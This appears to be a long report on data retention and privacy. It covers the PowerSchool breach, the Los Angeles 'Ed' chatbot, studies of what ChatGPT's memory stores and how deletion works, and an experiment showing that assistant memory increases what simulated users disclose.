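Access control would have done more than deletion to stop this attack, and a school that could make only one improvement should have started there. But a board can't know in advance which control will fail. PowerSchool had round-the-clock monitoring and outside certification, and its policy required multi-factor authentication on every system that supported it. Deleting old records would have protected former pupils even though these measures failed.

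### A customer that had left

Asking a supplier to delete data doesn't ensure that the supplier will delete it. A school division in Alberta ended its contract with PowerSchool in 2021. In July 2022 its staff noticed their old system was still online and asked PowerSchool to take it down and purge the data. PowerSchool replied two weeks later that the decommissioning was complete. In January 2025 the division learned that the hacker had taken its data, and its staff found they could still log in.

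Alberta's commissioner concluded that PowerSchool had broken its agreement, though neither side had properly dealt with deletion when the contract ended. PowerSchool's confirmation covered the system but not the data. PowerSchool shut the system down that month, but when the commissioner reported in November, it was still unclear whether it had erased the data. A school division in Saskatchewan had a very similar experience. PowerSchool blamed "unintentional implementation gaps" and wrote a new policy under which it will give former customers a certificate of destruction.

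### Contracts that nobody checked

The Canadian reports show that a school board's power to negotiate can make little difference in practice. In Ontario, some agreements with PowerSchool dated from 2011, and some boards had no signed agreement, only a yearly quote that referred to PowerSchool's standard terms. Few agreements contained a retention schedule. Many required the schools' users to use multi-factor authentication where it was available, but the investigator found no such requirement for PowerSchool's own staff.

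Better contract wording would not have been enough. Alberta's commissioner found that the security terms in the agreements there looked adequate, but that PowerSchool's practices did not meet them. The Newfoundland and Labrador commissioner likewise concluded that the main problem was PowerSchool's failure to keep its commitments. PowerSchool told customers about the attack ten days after discovering it, although various agreements required notice within 24, 48 or 72 hours. The company argued that the notice period began only once it had confirmed whose data the hacker had taken. Alberta's commissioner rejected this because the agreement there required notice within 72 hours of any access by a third party.

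Most Ontario boards had no formal way of checking that PowerSchool was doing what it had promised. Several relied on statements on its website that it held security certifications. Most of the boards' contracts entitled them to the latest audit reports, but when the investigator had the boards ask for them, PowerSchool refused until it received assurances of confidentiality. One of the main audits had left out the support portal, as had the yearly penetration test, in which hired experts try to break in.

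All three commissioners held the public bodies responsible for overseeing their supplier. Some Alberta schools thought this unrealistic, because they had neither the technical skill nor the legal authority to inspect PowerSchool's systems, and each was a negligible part of its business. One said that large boards had no other way to send the province the data it requires. Alberta's commissioner accepted that schools had little bargaining power but still held them to the law. She and her Ontario counterpart urged their governments to use public purchasing to give schools more bargaining power, according to *Ontario and Alberta privacy commissioners release investigation findings into PowerSchool breach* (Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta, 2025). This is a sensible answer to the schools' complaint, because a province can threaten to take away far more business than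 a single board.

### What PowerSchool agreed to do

Most of PowerSchool's changes concern access. It now requires multi-factor authentication for its staff, has removed the "always on" option, and limits how many schools' systems one support worker can enter in a day. Canada's federal privacy commissioner opened an investigation in February 2025 and discontinued it that July in return for further commitments. PowerSchool had until the end of the year to provide evidence of stronger monitoring and a review of staff privileges, and until March 2026 to renew a security certification and submit an independent assessment, according to Global News' *Federal probe into massive PowerSchool data breach is being discontinued*.

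These commitments don't shorten how long a current customer keeps a former pupil's record, because the schools decide that. Many Ontario boards said they were writing retention policies for the 2025–26 school year, and one had begun reviewing which details to delete every year, such as a former student's medical notes and phone number. Newfoundland and Labrador is reviewing everything it holds in PowerSchool and updating its deletion schedule, according to the government's *Provincial Government Responds*.

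### Ed in Los Angeles

Los Angeles Unified, the second-largest school district in the United States, launched a chatbot called Ed in March 2024. The district promoted Ed, which appeared as a smiling sun, as a personal assistant for every student. It was supposed to direct students to suitable resources and assignments and encourage them to keep going, according to *An Education Chatbot Company Collapsed. Where Did the Student Data Go?* (Young, 2024). LAist reported that Ed could also connect students to mental health resources, tell them what the cafeteria was serving and wake them up in the morning. The district hired a young company called AllHere to build it, under a contract worth up to $6 million over five years.

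Ed combined a chatbot with the district's records about the student using it. Assistants with persistent memory also use records about the user, but they mostly build those records themselves from conversations.

In June 2024 AllHere furloughed most of its staff because of financial difficulties, and its founder and chief executive, Joanna Smith-Griffin, left. The district turned Ed off. Within weeks Chris Whiteley, a former senior director of software engineering at AllHere, complained publicly about the software. *Whistleblower* (Keierleber, 2024) reported that Whiteley had emailed the district and others about these problems before the company collapsed. Whiteley said nobody at the district replied.

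He alleged that the software put students' personal information into every prompt, even when it was irrelevant to the question. He also said it shared those prompts with outside companies that didn't need them and processed seven out of eight requests on servers overseas. According to the Los Angeles Times (2024), these practices would have violated AllHere's contract.

If Whiteley was right about the prompts, Ed worked like the simplest kind of assistant memory, in which the model receives everything on file with each new query. A student who asks what is for lunch doesn't need to send her name to anyone. If she asked Ed ten questions a day over a 180-day school year, her details would be sent 1,800 times, perhaps to several companies each time. To prevent this, the software would have to send only the data each question needs. Limiting how long the district keeps its records would not stop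 the unnecessary sharing.

The district replied that its security measures would protect student data whatever happened to AllHere, because they barred the company from storing the data outside the United States without permission. That doesn't fully answer Whiteley, who complained about where AllHere processed requests. A ban is also not evidence that a company obeyed it, as PowerSchool's customers discovered.

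### Allegations and proceedings

Whiteley was in a position to know how the software worked, but he had also recently lost his job there. Investigators from the district's inspector general interviewed him on 2 July 2024, according to LA School Report, and he came away thinking they "were after the truth". The interview doesn't confirm his claims, which remain allegations.

In November 2024 federal prosecutors charged Smith-Griffin with securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors* (2024). The case concerns what she told investors and has no direct bearing on how Ed handled students' data, though it suggests that the district knew little about the finances of a company it had trusted with children's records.

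Alberto Carvalho, the superintendent who had championed Ed, resigned in June 2026 during an FBI investigation. He denied wrongdoing and had not been charged at that point. KFYI's *Carvalho Resigns As L.A. Schools Superintendent* (2026) says the investigation was into the chatbot project. The Heritage Foundation's *AllHere Chatbot Scandal Shows How Not to Deploy AI* says more cautiously that media reports have linked the investigation to the project. His resignation isn't evidence that Ed exposed anyone's data.

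The criticisms of how the district bought Ed don't depend on any of these proceedings. Experts told Education Week (2024) that the district had not clearly defined the problem Ed was supposed to solve, had chosen an inexperienced supplier, had set an overambitious timetable and had not properly protected student data. Data minimisation is nearly impossible without a clear purpose, because nobody can tell which records an assistant needs until they know what it is for.

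### The security case for keeping less

Data minimisation protects people even if nobody foresees what will go wrong. Once a record has been deleted everywhere, it can't be exposed by a stolen password, careless support staff or a bankrupt supplier. Leaving a student's name out of a prompt means that no company that later handles the prompt has to keep the name safe.

Old records also make a breach harder to deal with, because the people whose records a school has least reason to keep are the hardest to warn. Ontario's boards no longer had current addresses for many former students, so they relied on website notices and the media to reach them. Someone who left school in 1990 and moved away might never learn that a hacker has their health card number.

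Old information can turn out to be useful, but some kinds are more likely to be needed than others, which is a reason to treat them differently. A former pupil may need proof of her qualifications 20 years later, but she'll never need her locker combination. The optional health card field is a harder example, because a school might have needed the number in an emergency. But that benefit was small when a parent or hospital could supply the number, and it ended when the child left, while the risk continued for as long as the school kept the number.

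Companies that make AI assistants face the same temptation on a larger scale. A company gets much of the benefit of keeping conversations, through a better product, but its users suffer most of the harm if those conversations leak. A company that decides alone how long to keep them is therefore likely to keep them too long. Deleting conversations protects them from later theft, although even a short record can reveal a great deal.

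### A retention schedule for conversations

Alberta's seven-year rule works for schools because pupils eventually leave. If it were applied literally to an assistant, the seven years would start when the user closed the account, which many users may never do. A useful schedule would have to count from each conversation instead.

The table compares some possible schedules for a person who has had five conversations a day for ten years, or 18,250 in all.

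| When the company deletes a conversation | Conversations still stored after ten years |
|---|---|
| Seven years after the account closes | 18,250 |
| Seven years after the conversation | 12,775 |
| One year after the conversation | 1,825 |
| 90 days after the conversation | 450 |

If an assistant copied the school rule exactly, a thief could still take this person's entire history. Even deleting each conversation after seven years would leave 70 per cent of them, so an assistant needs a much shorter period than a school to get a comparable benefit. One year is a reasonable default for most people. It covers annual tasks such as tax returns and exams, and would remove nine-tenths of this person's history. Users who want a longer record could choose to keep one, or mark individual conversations to save.

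A record's age is only a rough guide to its usefulness, though. A note about a penicillin allergy may matter more after ten years than last week's dinner plans do now. The company could delete the transcript after a year and keep a short statement about the allergy if the user has confirmed it. This resembles the Ontario board's plan to review its records by type and purge what it no longer needs. Deleting the transcript would also remove any mention of what the user was afraid of, who else was ill or which hospital they went to.

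The schedule would have to cover everything the company has made from a conversation. Saved memories, summaries, search indexes and inferred traits can all outlast the chats they came from, as saved memories do in ChatGPT. If the company deletes a conversation about a divorce but keeps a note that the user is recently divorced, it still has that fact in a more convenient form. Each saved item therefore needs its own expiry date, or a date by which the user has to renew it. The company should delete some information, such as a passport number pasted in to fill out a form, as soon as the task is done.

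Users also need to be able to check that their data has been deleted. Alberta's commissioner recommended that PowerSchool remove a former customer's data from its systems within a reasonable time, and the company's new certificates at least give customers a document they can use to hold it accountable. An assistant company could similarly tell users which data stores it had cleared and when its backups would expire. A message that a conversation "is no longer available" could be true without meaning that the data was deleted, like PowerSchool's assurance to the school division in 2022.

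### When the supplier fails or changes hands

Retention schedules rarely address who will delete the data if a vendor collapses, as AllHere did. Somebody has to find the copies, erase them and ask any outside companies to do the same, but AllHere had furloughed most of its employees. The district still had a contract, but a company without money has little to fear from a lawsuit, just as Edmodo had little to fear from a penalty it couldn't pay.

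Users of a failed assistant would be in a weaker position than Los Angeles was. They would have no negotiated contract, and once the service went offline, they would probably lose the settings page where they could have deleted the memories the assistant had saved about them. If the assistant had run on another company's model, that company, which users may never have heard of, might hold copies of some prompts under its own retention rules.

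A sale is less chaotic, but users would have to trust a company they hadn't chosen, and they might not notice the change until new terms arrived. The buyer normally wants the customers, and their stored history helps keep them. American bankruptcy law restricts the sale of personal information if the failed company's privacy policy promised not to transfer it, but many policies allow transfers in a sale. In Europe, purpose limitation would still bind the buyer, so it couldn't simply use memories collected for personal assistance for advertising.

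Companies can prepare for this while they are still solvent. They could promise to delete users' memories if the service closes, and to ask users before passing those memories to a buyer. They could also set aside money for this work and require the outside companies that process prompts to delete them on a fixed schedule. Automatic expiry is the most dependable measure because most of the deletion happens before the company gets into trouble. If a service with a one-year limit fails, the administrators or buyer take over at most a year of users' conversations, plus whatever users chose to keep.

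## ChatGPT's memory: what it stores and who decides

ChatGPT keeps an ordinary chat until the user deletes it, and its memory feature makes a second record from what the user wrote. OpenAI has rebuilt that feature several times since 2024. In the earliest version, users could read everything it had saved in a list of short entries. Now a background process selects most of what ChatGPT carries into later chats, and the user sees a summary.

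### From a list to a summary

OpenAI began testing memory in February 2024 with a small share of users. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) said that people could ask ChatGPT to remember something specific or "let it pick up details itself". By September 2024 the feature had reached free users as well as subscribers, and OpenAI had added a notice whenever ChatGPT saved something.

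In April 2025, ChatGPT began to draw on all of a subscriber's past conversations as well as the saved entries. That June, free users got a lighter version that covered recent conversations. The change did not apply to people who had already opted out of memory, which implies it applied to everyone else unless they opted out.

OpenAI calls the background process "dreaming", and in June 2026 it made dreaming the basis of the whole memory feature. The company said saved entries had depended on strong cues, such as the word "remember", and had become outdated. The new process updates memories over time, so a note that someone is going to Singapore in July becomes a note that they went. OpenAI started with Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States and planned to reach other countries and free users within weeks. Users can switch back to the old list where that option is available.

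OpenAI's help page says that memory features and controls vary by plan, region, platform and workspace, but it doesn't give a general default for each plan or age. The newer memory is off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare and in Enterprise workspaces set up for regulated data, where administrators decide who may use it. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, the parent can manage some of the memory settings. Even with memory off, ChatGPT can still use limited context for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

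In 2024, temporary chats neither used memory nor added to it. InternetUA's *ChatGPT вас не забув* (2026) reported on 1 September that users could now choose, before the first message, whether a temporary chat may read their existing memories. The chat still creates no new memories unless the user saves it, which turns it into a regular chat. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* says the company may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety.

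In October 2026 OpenAI also began letting users lock chats with a PIN. The lock hides a chat from the user's history and search, but Tronco (2026) points out in *ChatGPT now lets you lock private chats with a PIN* that it doesn't change how OpenAI stores the chat or uses it for training. It also doesn't remove anything ChatGPT remembered before the user locked the chat.

### One remark

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an example from January 2026. A user typed "I prefer work life balance" into ChatGPT without asking it to remember anything. The app displayed "Updated saved memory" and added the entry "User prefers work-life balance".

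To save an entry, the model calls a tool named "bio" while it is answering and passes it a sentence about the user. If that sentence is about wanting to work less, and the user asks two months later for help choosing between two job offers, the model will have the sentence in its prompt and may recommend the job with shorter hours. That may be what the user wants, but they might have made the remark after one bad week, and the entry doesn't record the circumstances.

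Under the 2026 design, the background process could pick up the remark after the conversation ended and combine it with other details about the person's work. A list headed "Sources" may appear below the later reply and link to the original chat. OpenAI warns that this list may not show everything that shaped the reply.

### The entries of 80 users

Dash and colleagues studied what ChatGPT saves in ordinary use. They recruited 80 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each had held at least 100 conversations with ChatGPT and used it actively for at least 90 days. The participants used their right of access under the GDPR to get their chat histories from OpenAI, then donated them. The researchers searched the histories for records of the bio tool and traced each one to the message that had triggered it. They found 2,050 entries from 65 of the 80 people,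 about 32 each.

To see how often users asked for an entry, the researchers searched the triggering messages for phrases such as "remember", "note that", "store" and "add to memory". Only 84 messages, or 4 per cent, contained one, so ChatGPT created 96 per cent of the entries without a detected request. Just 25 people had ever made such a request. OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* describes saved memories as details "you have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember", but very few of these entries fit that description.

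A keyword search misses requests phrased in other words, such as "from now on, call me Sam". The phrases the researchers list are also all in English, while 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages. The exact percentage is therefore uncertain, but the finding that most entries were automatic is secure. Even if the search missed four out of five requests, people would have asked for only about a fifth of the entries.

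The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, classify each entry using definitions from the GDPR. It marked 28 per cent of the entries as containing personal data and 7 per cent as containing special category data, which covers subjects such as health, religion and sexual orientation. More than half of the participants had at least one entry containing special category data. Health was the most common subject.

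These figures are less certain. Two researchers labelled 100 entries by hand, and the model agreed with them 74 per cent of the time on average. If all the disagreements were errors in the same direction, the true share of entries with personal data could be as low as 2 per cent or as high as 54, rather than 28, though some errors probably cancel out. The labels also define personal data more narrowly than the GDPR, which covers any information relating to an identifiable person and so would include nearly every entry tied to an account, even a taste for Thai food. The 28 per cent is closer to the share of entries that contain identifying details such as a name or an occupation.

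In January 2026, OpenAI still said on its help page that it had trained ChatGPT not to remember sensitive details, such as health information, unless the user asked. About 140 of the 2,050 entries (7 per cent) were special category entries. If the labels are roughly right, around 60 of these would have gone against that policy even if all 84 detected requests had concerned sensitive subjects. OpenAI's current help page says instead that "Sensitive information can appear in Memory if you share it".

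**Psychological content.** GPT-4o also classified 52 per cent of the entries as describing a mental state, such as a desire, an intention, an emotion or a belief, and its classifications matched the researchers' 93 per cent of the time. Some entries were intimate. One recorded that a user had been feeling lonely despite having friends and family, and another that someone feared failure when making career decisions. But 73 per cent of the psychological entries contained a desire, which the researchers defined to include any preference, so "User wants concise answers" would qualify. Only 14 per cent, or about 7 per cent of all entries, described an emotion.

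Dash and colleagues report that 84 per cent of memory entries are grounded in what the user said. The figure measures word overlap, so it means that, on average, 84 per cent of an entry's words appeared in the user's messages or in earlier entries. When entries were compared only with the message that triggered them, the figure was 47 per cent. A long chat history contains most common words, so a high overlap is weak evidence that an entry is true. Including earlier entries is also somewhat circular, because a mistaken entry can then support a later one that repeats it.

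For a better test, the study used GPT-4o to judge whether each entry followed from the user's history. The researchers checked 50 of its ratings and mostly agreed. GPT-4o rated 77 per cent of entries as stated or paraphrased, 14 per cent as reasonable inferences, 5 per cent as weakly supported and 4 per cent as unsupported. When someone asked for "bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT stored that they liked Nirvana, which is probably true. Some of the entries rated unsupported came from uploaded files that GPT-4o had no access to. Invented entries therefore seem to have been rare, but users may not want even accurate entries kept.

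The participants chose to hand over their chat histories, and people with more to hide were presumably less willing. Nearly three-quarters of the participants were men, and two-thirds were under 35. The study covers only the older saved entries. Anything ChatGPT derived from chat history in the background would have left no record in the bio tool, so the percentages can't be applied to the 2026 design.

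### Attribution Shield

Dash and colleagues propose a tool called Attribution Shield, which would warn people before they send a message. It predicts what memory ChatGPT might create from the message and, if the prediction contains personal information, suggests a more general wording. For example, it suggests replacing "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" with "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

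The researchers built it from three openly available language models, giving them examples of messages and the memory entries that followed. The entries these models produced were reasonably similar to ChatGPT's real ones. They then tested the rewording on about 36 messages. GPT-4o rated at least 94 per cent of the new versions as revealing less about the user, and the researchers thought that about nine in ten would still get a useful answer.

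That test was small and rated only single messages. A user who asks five general questions about quitting cannabis has revealed nearly as much as one who admits to smoking it, and a process that reads the whole chat history could infer that they smoke it. General wording also hurts the answer more when it depends on the person's details. One participant listed their own symptoms and test results and asked about diabetes, and an assistant can say little about symptoms it hasn't been told. The tool would also have to read every message, so users would need to run a fairly large model themselves or trust another company with their chats.

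### A larger set of entries

In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella examined 12,112 memory entries from 766 users, including people in India, Brazil and Pakistan. Only 0.6 per cent showed any sign that the user had requested them, compared with the 4 per cent that Dash and colleagues found. Garimella doesn't explain how the labelling model, GPT-5, recognised a request, and the text of an entry often wouldn't reveal one. Both studies found that requests are rare, but their figures may differ because of their methods.

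About 65 per cent of the entries contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a way of working. A typical one recorded that the user was building an app with a particular programming library. Garimella also counted 84 highly sensitive entries, which made up 0.7 per cent of the total but came from 46 people, or 6 per cent of the users. These entries included lists of psychiatric drugs with doses, a record of missed mortgage payments and a database password that a student had pasted in while asking for help with homework.

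Garimella also counted 703 entries, belonging to more than a quarter of the users, in which ChatGPT had stored identifying information about someone else, such as a child's name and age, a spouse's employer or an ex-partner's behaviour. The smaller study did not count such entries.

Garimella calls the work a first pass. It took a few hours with AI coding tools and cost less than $10, and he only spot-checked the labels. He read the passwords and drug lists himself, so they are reliable as examples, but his percentages are rougher than those of Dash and colleagues.

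### What deletion removes

A fact about a user can exist in several places in ChatGPT, and each control affects only some of them. These are OpenAI's current rules for personal accounts:

| What the user does | What OpenAI removes | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a chat | The chat, from the account at once and from OpenAI's systems within 30 days | Any saved memory made from it |
| Deletes a saved memory | The entry, although logs of it may last up to 30 days | The chat in which the user mentioned it |
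| Turns off "Reference chat history" | What ChatGPT derived from past chats, within 30 days | The chats and the saved memories |
| Chooses "Delete and turn off memory" | The remembered information shown in the summary | The chats |
| Chooses "Don't mention this again" | Nothing | Everything, though ChatGPT should mention it less |
| Disconnects an app | ChatGPT's future access to the app | Earlier chats that used its content |

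To remove one fact completely, a user may have to delete it from the summary, the saved memories, the chats, and any uploaded files or connected apps. If they clear the memory but leave the chats, ChatGPT may recreate the same memory when they turn the feature back on.

According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company can keep a deleted chat past the 30-day limit if it has already removed the details linking the chat to the account, or if security or the law requires it.

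### The 2025 preservation order

The legal exception became important in a copyright case that The New York Times brought against OpenAI in December 2023. On 13 May 2025, the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep all the ChatGPT output it would otherwise have deleted, even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*). Willison (2025) noted that the order also covered temporary chats.

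OpenAI argued that it already kept tens of billions of conversations, so the deleted ones would add little. Wang was not persuaded. At a hearing that January, she had imagined a user who got around the newspaper's paywall with ChatGPT, heard about the lawsuit and asked OpenAI to delete the evidence. If such users delete more chats than other people, infringement will look rarer in the remaining chats than it was. On 26 June, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order and called this a "permissible inference", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

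OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explained that the order covered Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts. It did not affect Enterprise or Edu accounts, or businesses whose agreements with OpenAI meant it stored none of their data. OpenAI could therefore still delete a student's chats on time if they were in a university's Edu workspace, but not if they were in the student's personal account.

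OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required OpenAI to keep the data it had already preserved, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. If an American used a temporary chat in June 2025 to avoid leaving a record, OpenAI was therefore still storing that chat in October.

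The order did not give those chats to the newspaper, and OpenAI said only a small, audited legal and security team could access them. In a separate dispute, the court required OpenAI to produce a sample of 20 million ChatGPT logs with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that requirement on 5 January 2026, as Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When chats become evidence* (2026) reported. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, a partisan account, says the company complied and tightly controlled access.

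Courts routinely require companies to preserve evidence, so any company that offers an AI assistant could receive a preservation order like the one OpenAI called an overreach. Users who delete a chat depend on the company to erase it before a court orders it kept. OpenAI never stored some business customers' data, so it had no data from them to preserve.

### What users understand

ChatGPT's memory controls help only people who know the feature exists. OpenAI says the summary they can read may omit details that are less relevant or "unsuitable for the summary".

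Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China about how they thought ChatGPT's memory worked. Some believed it lasted only for one conversation. Others thought ChatGPT remembered because the company trained the model on their chats. A third group described something close to the real mechanism, in which software summarizes a conversation and stores the important parts. Many said they didn't know, including an AI researcher who had never used the feature.

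These mistakes can lead people to use the wrong control. Someone who thinks memory ends with the conversation will start a new chat to get a fresh answer, but the new chat may draw on the old one. Someone who thinks memory is training may turn off the training setting and assume that ChatGPT has stopped remembering, although memory has a separate setting. The participants were aged 19 to 27, and several named older versions of ChatGPT among the tools they used. The interviews show what kinds of misunderstanding exist, but not how common each one is.

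Changes to the memory design add to the confusion. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a post on OpenAI's forum, Deltarune worried that the new summary was displacing the list of entries. A reply said the summary was not meant to replace the list, but OpenAI's help page presents the two as alternatives that users switch between and calls the list "legacy".

### Claude and Gemini

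Vonk (2026) checked the companies' help pages on 6 September for *Which AI assistant?* and found that Claude's memory is on by default on every personal plan, including the free one, but only paying users can search their old chats. Gemini's memory requires a personal account, a user aged 18 or over, and a setting that saves the user's activity. Google also trains its models on saved activity, so Gemini users can't have memory without saving data that Google uses for training. ChatGPT has separate settings for the two, so a user can keep memory on and turn training off.

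The assistants also differ in what they save without being asked. Claude doesn't save information about health, religion and similar subjects by default, while OpenAI advises people to use an unpersonalized temporary chat when they don't want ChatGPT to remember something. ChatGPT users therefore have to predict that a conversation will become sensitive, and many won't, because a request for dinner ideas can turn into a discussion of an eating disorder.

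### The case for automatic memory

If ChatGPT had saved only what people asked it to, it would have stored no memories for 40 of the 65 people in Dash's study. OpenAI compares using the early version of ChatGPT's memory to talking to someone who "took a few notes" and forgot everything else.

In one of its examples, an underwater photographer asks what equipment is needed for automatic flash. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general checklist and leaves the photographer to work out what is compatible. With memory of the photographer's camera, housing and flashes, it names the part to buy. Few people would think to save a list of their flashes in advance. Zhang's participants wanted the same continuity. One liked not having to re-enter everything during a long assignment.

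OpenAI's tests suggest that the automatic system works better than saved entries alone. Inbenta's *OpenAI ChatGPT Dreaming V3 Doubles Memory Recall, Rolls Out to All Users* (2026) reports that ChatGPT scored 41.5 per cent for recalling facts about the user in 2024, when it had only saved entries. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives scores of 67.9 per cent for 2025 and 82.8 per cent for 2026. On questions whose right answer changes over time, the score rose from 52.2 per cent in 2025 to 75.1 per cent in 2026. These tests measure whether ChatGPT uses a fact correctly, so remembering a user's diagnosis would score the same as remembering their camera.

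Most of what ChatGPT stores is mundane, and much of the benefit of memory probably comes from those ordinary facts. That benefit is a good reason to save them automatically, but a weaker reason to save sensitive facts automatically too. The software could save details of the photographer's equipment without asking, but check with the user before keeping anything about health, religion or another person's private life.

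Dash's figures suggest that people would get few questions, which weakens the objection that they would tire of them. The 65 people had about 140 special category entries, or roughly two questions each over at least three months of use. A cautious filter that flagged a quarter of all entries would raise that to about eight each, and questions about other people would add some more. The 2026 design makes the questions harder to time, because the background process may run after the user has left. ChatGPT could hold sensitive items on the summary page and leave them out of replies until the user approves them.

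## Why storing less does not always reveal less

Deleting old conversations protects them from theft, as the PowerSchool attack showed for school records. But a record's size only partly determines how much it reveals about a person. In an experiment from October 2026, simulated users wrote less to an assistant that remembered them than to one that didn't, yet the first assistant's record revealed more about them.

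### Three hundred simulated users

In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) asked whether an assistant's use of its memory changes what people later tell it. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, played 300 users. Each user's 24 attributes, including age, income, occupation, marital status, citizenship and health insurance, came from one real respondent to a 2024 U.S. Census Bureau survey.

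Each user held 80 conversations with an assistant and made one everyday request in each. Claude wrote the requests in advance, so a user made the same ones whether memory was on or off. The researchers ran this with each of four models as the assistant: GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra from OpenAI, and two models with downloadable weights, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek V4-Flash. The assistant's instructions neither encouraged nor discouraged personal questions.

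After each conversation, the assistant's model summarized what the user had said and added the summary to a record. The assistant could read earlier summaries during a conversation only when memory was on, but the summaries accumulated either way. After every fifth conversation, the model read the whole record and guessed the user's 24 attributes. Both settings produced the same kind of record, so any difference in what it revealed had to come from the conversations.

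### Measuring leakage

The researchers measured leakage as the share of a user's attributes that the model guessed correctly from the record. Some attributes overlap, since anyone who knows a person's household income can often guess their personal income. The researchers therefore gave less weight to attributes that go closely with others. Let rₐᵦ measure how closely attributes a and b go together, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (each determines the other). The raw weight of attribute a is

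qₐ = 1 / (1 + Σ rₐᵦ)

where the sum runs over all the other attributes. Dividing each raw weight by their total gives the final weight wₐ. For N users, leakage is

Leakage = (1/N) Σₚ Σₐ wₐ · cₚₐ

where cₚₐ is 1 if the guess about attribute a of user p is right and 0 if it is wrong or "undetermined".

Suppose the only three attributes were personal income, household income and military service. If each income determined the other and neither was related to military service, the raw weights would be ½, ½ and 1, and the final weights would be ¼, ¼ and ½. A record that revealed both incomes but not military service would have a leakage of 50 per cent, whereas a simple count would give 67 per cent.

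These were the results after 80 conversations:

| Assistant's model | User's words per conversation, memory off | Memory on | Leakage, memory off | Memory on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 241 | 212 | 51% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 229 | 198 | 57% | 65% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 268 | 236 | 50% | 56% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 257 | 224 | 55% | 60% |

On average, users wrote about an eighth less with memory on, but leakage rose from 53 to 59 per cent, or roughly one or two more attributes out of 24. The gap between memory on and off generally widened over the 80 conversations, which are few compared with years of real use. When the researchers gave the same records to two stronger models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3, both guessed more attributes correctly, and the gap was slightly larger.

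Most of the leakage did not depend on memory, though. A record from an assistant that never used earlier interactions still allowed correct guesses for about half the attributes. Some of those guesses were easy because attributes such as military service have only two possible values.

### The disclosure loop

In one simulated case, a user mentioned changing shifts at work. The assistant recorded this and took it for granted in a later conversation. The user confirmed it and, without being asked a prying question, added a new detail, which the assistant also recorded.

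Kaneko and colleagues found that, with memory on, 38 per cent of the assistant's replies carried forward something about the user that came only from an earlier conversation. A reply could do this by stating the fact, asking the user to confirm it, or presupposing it, as when an assistant tells someone to check with their landlord without asking whether they rent. Users confirmed 28 per cent of these mentions, corrected 5 per cent, and did not comment on most of the rest.

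The timing suggests that the assistant's replies caused the extra disclosure. In the first conversation, when there was nothing to remember, users stated attributes about equally often with memory on or off. The same was true of the opening message in later conversations, before the assistant had replied. After that, 18.5 per cent of users' messages stated an attribute with memory on, against 12.1 per cent with it off. Users had already hinted at most of these attributes, so their statements turned vague clues in the record into definite facts.

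The researchers then tried to break the loop by having a second model edit the assistant's replies in conversations 41 to 50. It removed every mention of certain attributes, chosen at random for each user. Users then stated 37 of every 1,000 such attributes for the first time, compared with 58 per 1,000 for attributes the model left alone. If each mention had affected only the user's next message, the difference would have been about 9 per 1,000 instead of 21. A mention therefore also made later mentions more likely, and those led to more disclosures.

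### Corrections and refusals

A user who notices the loop has no good way to stop it, because correcting a wrong guess about her income reveals her real income, and if she doesn't correct it, it may stay in the record. The model writing the summaries was instructed to record only what the user said, but it sometimes recorded the assistant's assumptions too. Only about 3 per cent of replies carried forward a wrong fact. Users corrected 31 per cent of those facts, and the model guessed 33 per cent of them again the next time it read the record.

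Refusing to answer also revealed information. In another version of the experiment, users were told not to state their attributes, and a filter blocked messages that did. Uninsured users declined to discuss health insurance 21 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for insured users. After a refusal, the model guessed "not covered" more often than it did without one. Its accuracy rose from 27 to 41 per cent for uninsured users but fell from 90 to 71 per cent for insured users. The researchers found similar shifts for citizenship, disability, unemployment and low income.

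People with something to hide refuse more often, so a refusal is a clue, but a poor one. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users have no insurance. At those rates, 21 of them and 63 of the 900 insured users would refuse. Only a quarter of the people who refused would be uninsured, so an assistant that took a refusal to mean the user had no insurance would usually be wrong. It would be safer to record nothing about the subject, not even the refusal.

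Claude played these users, who refused when it judged a subject too private. The researchers didn't assign refusals at random, so the figures are associations. Real people may also hold back on different subjects.

### Filters, anonymization and an instruction

Kaneko and colleagues compared several ways to reduce leakage. Claude also rated the replies from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and coherence (how well they fit what the user had said before). The table gives averages for the two models with downloadable weights.

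| Setting | Leakage | Helpfulness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory off | 53% | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Memory on | 58% | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Block messages that state an attribute | 53% | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| Also block messages that hint at one | 47% | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Anonymize users' messages | 49% | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Anonymize summaries before storing them | 51% | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Tell the assistant not to state or presuppose attributes | 53% | 4.3 | 4.2 |

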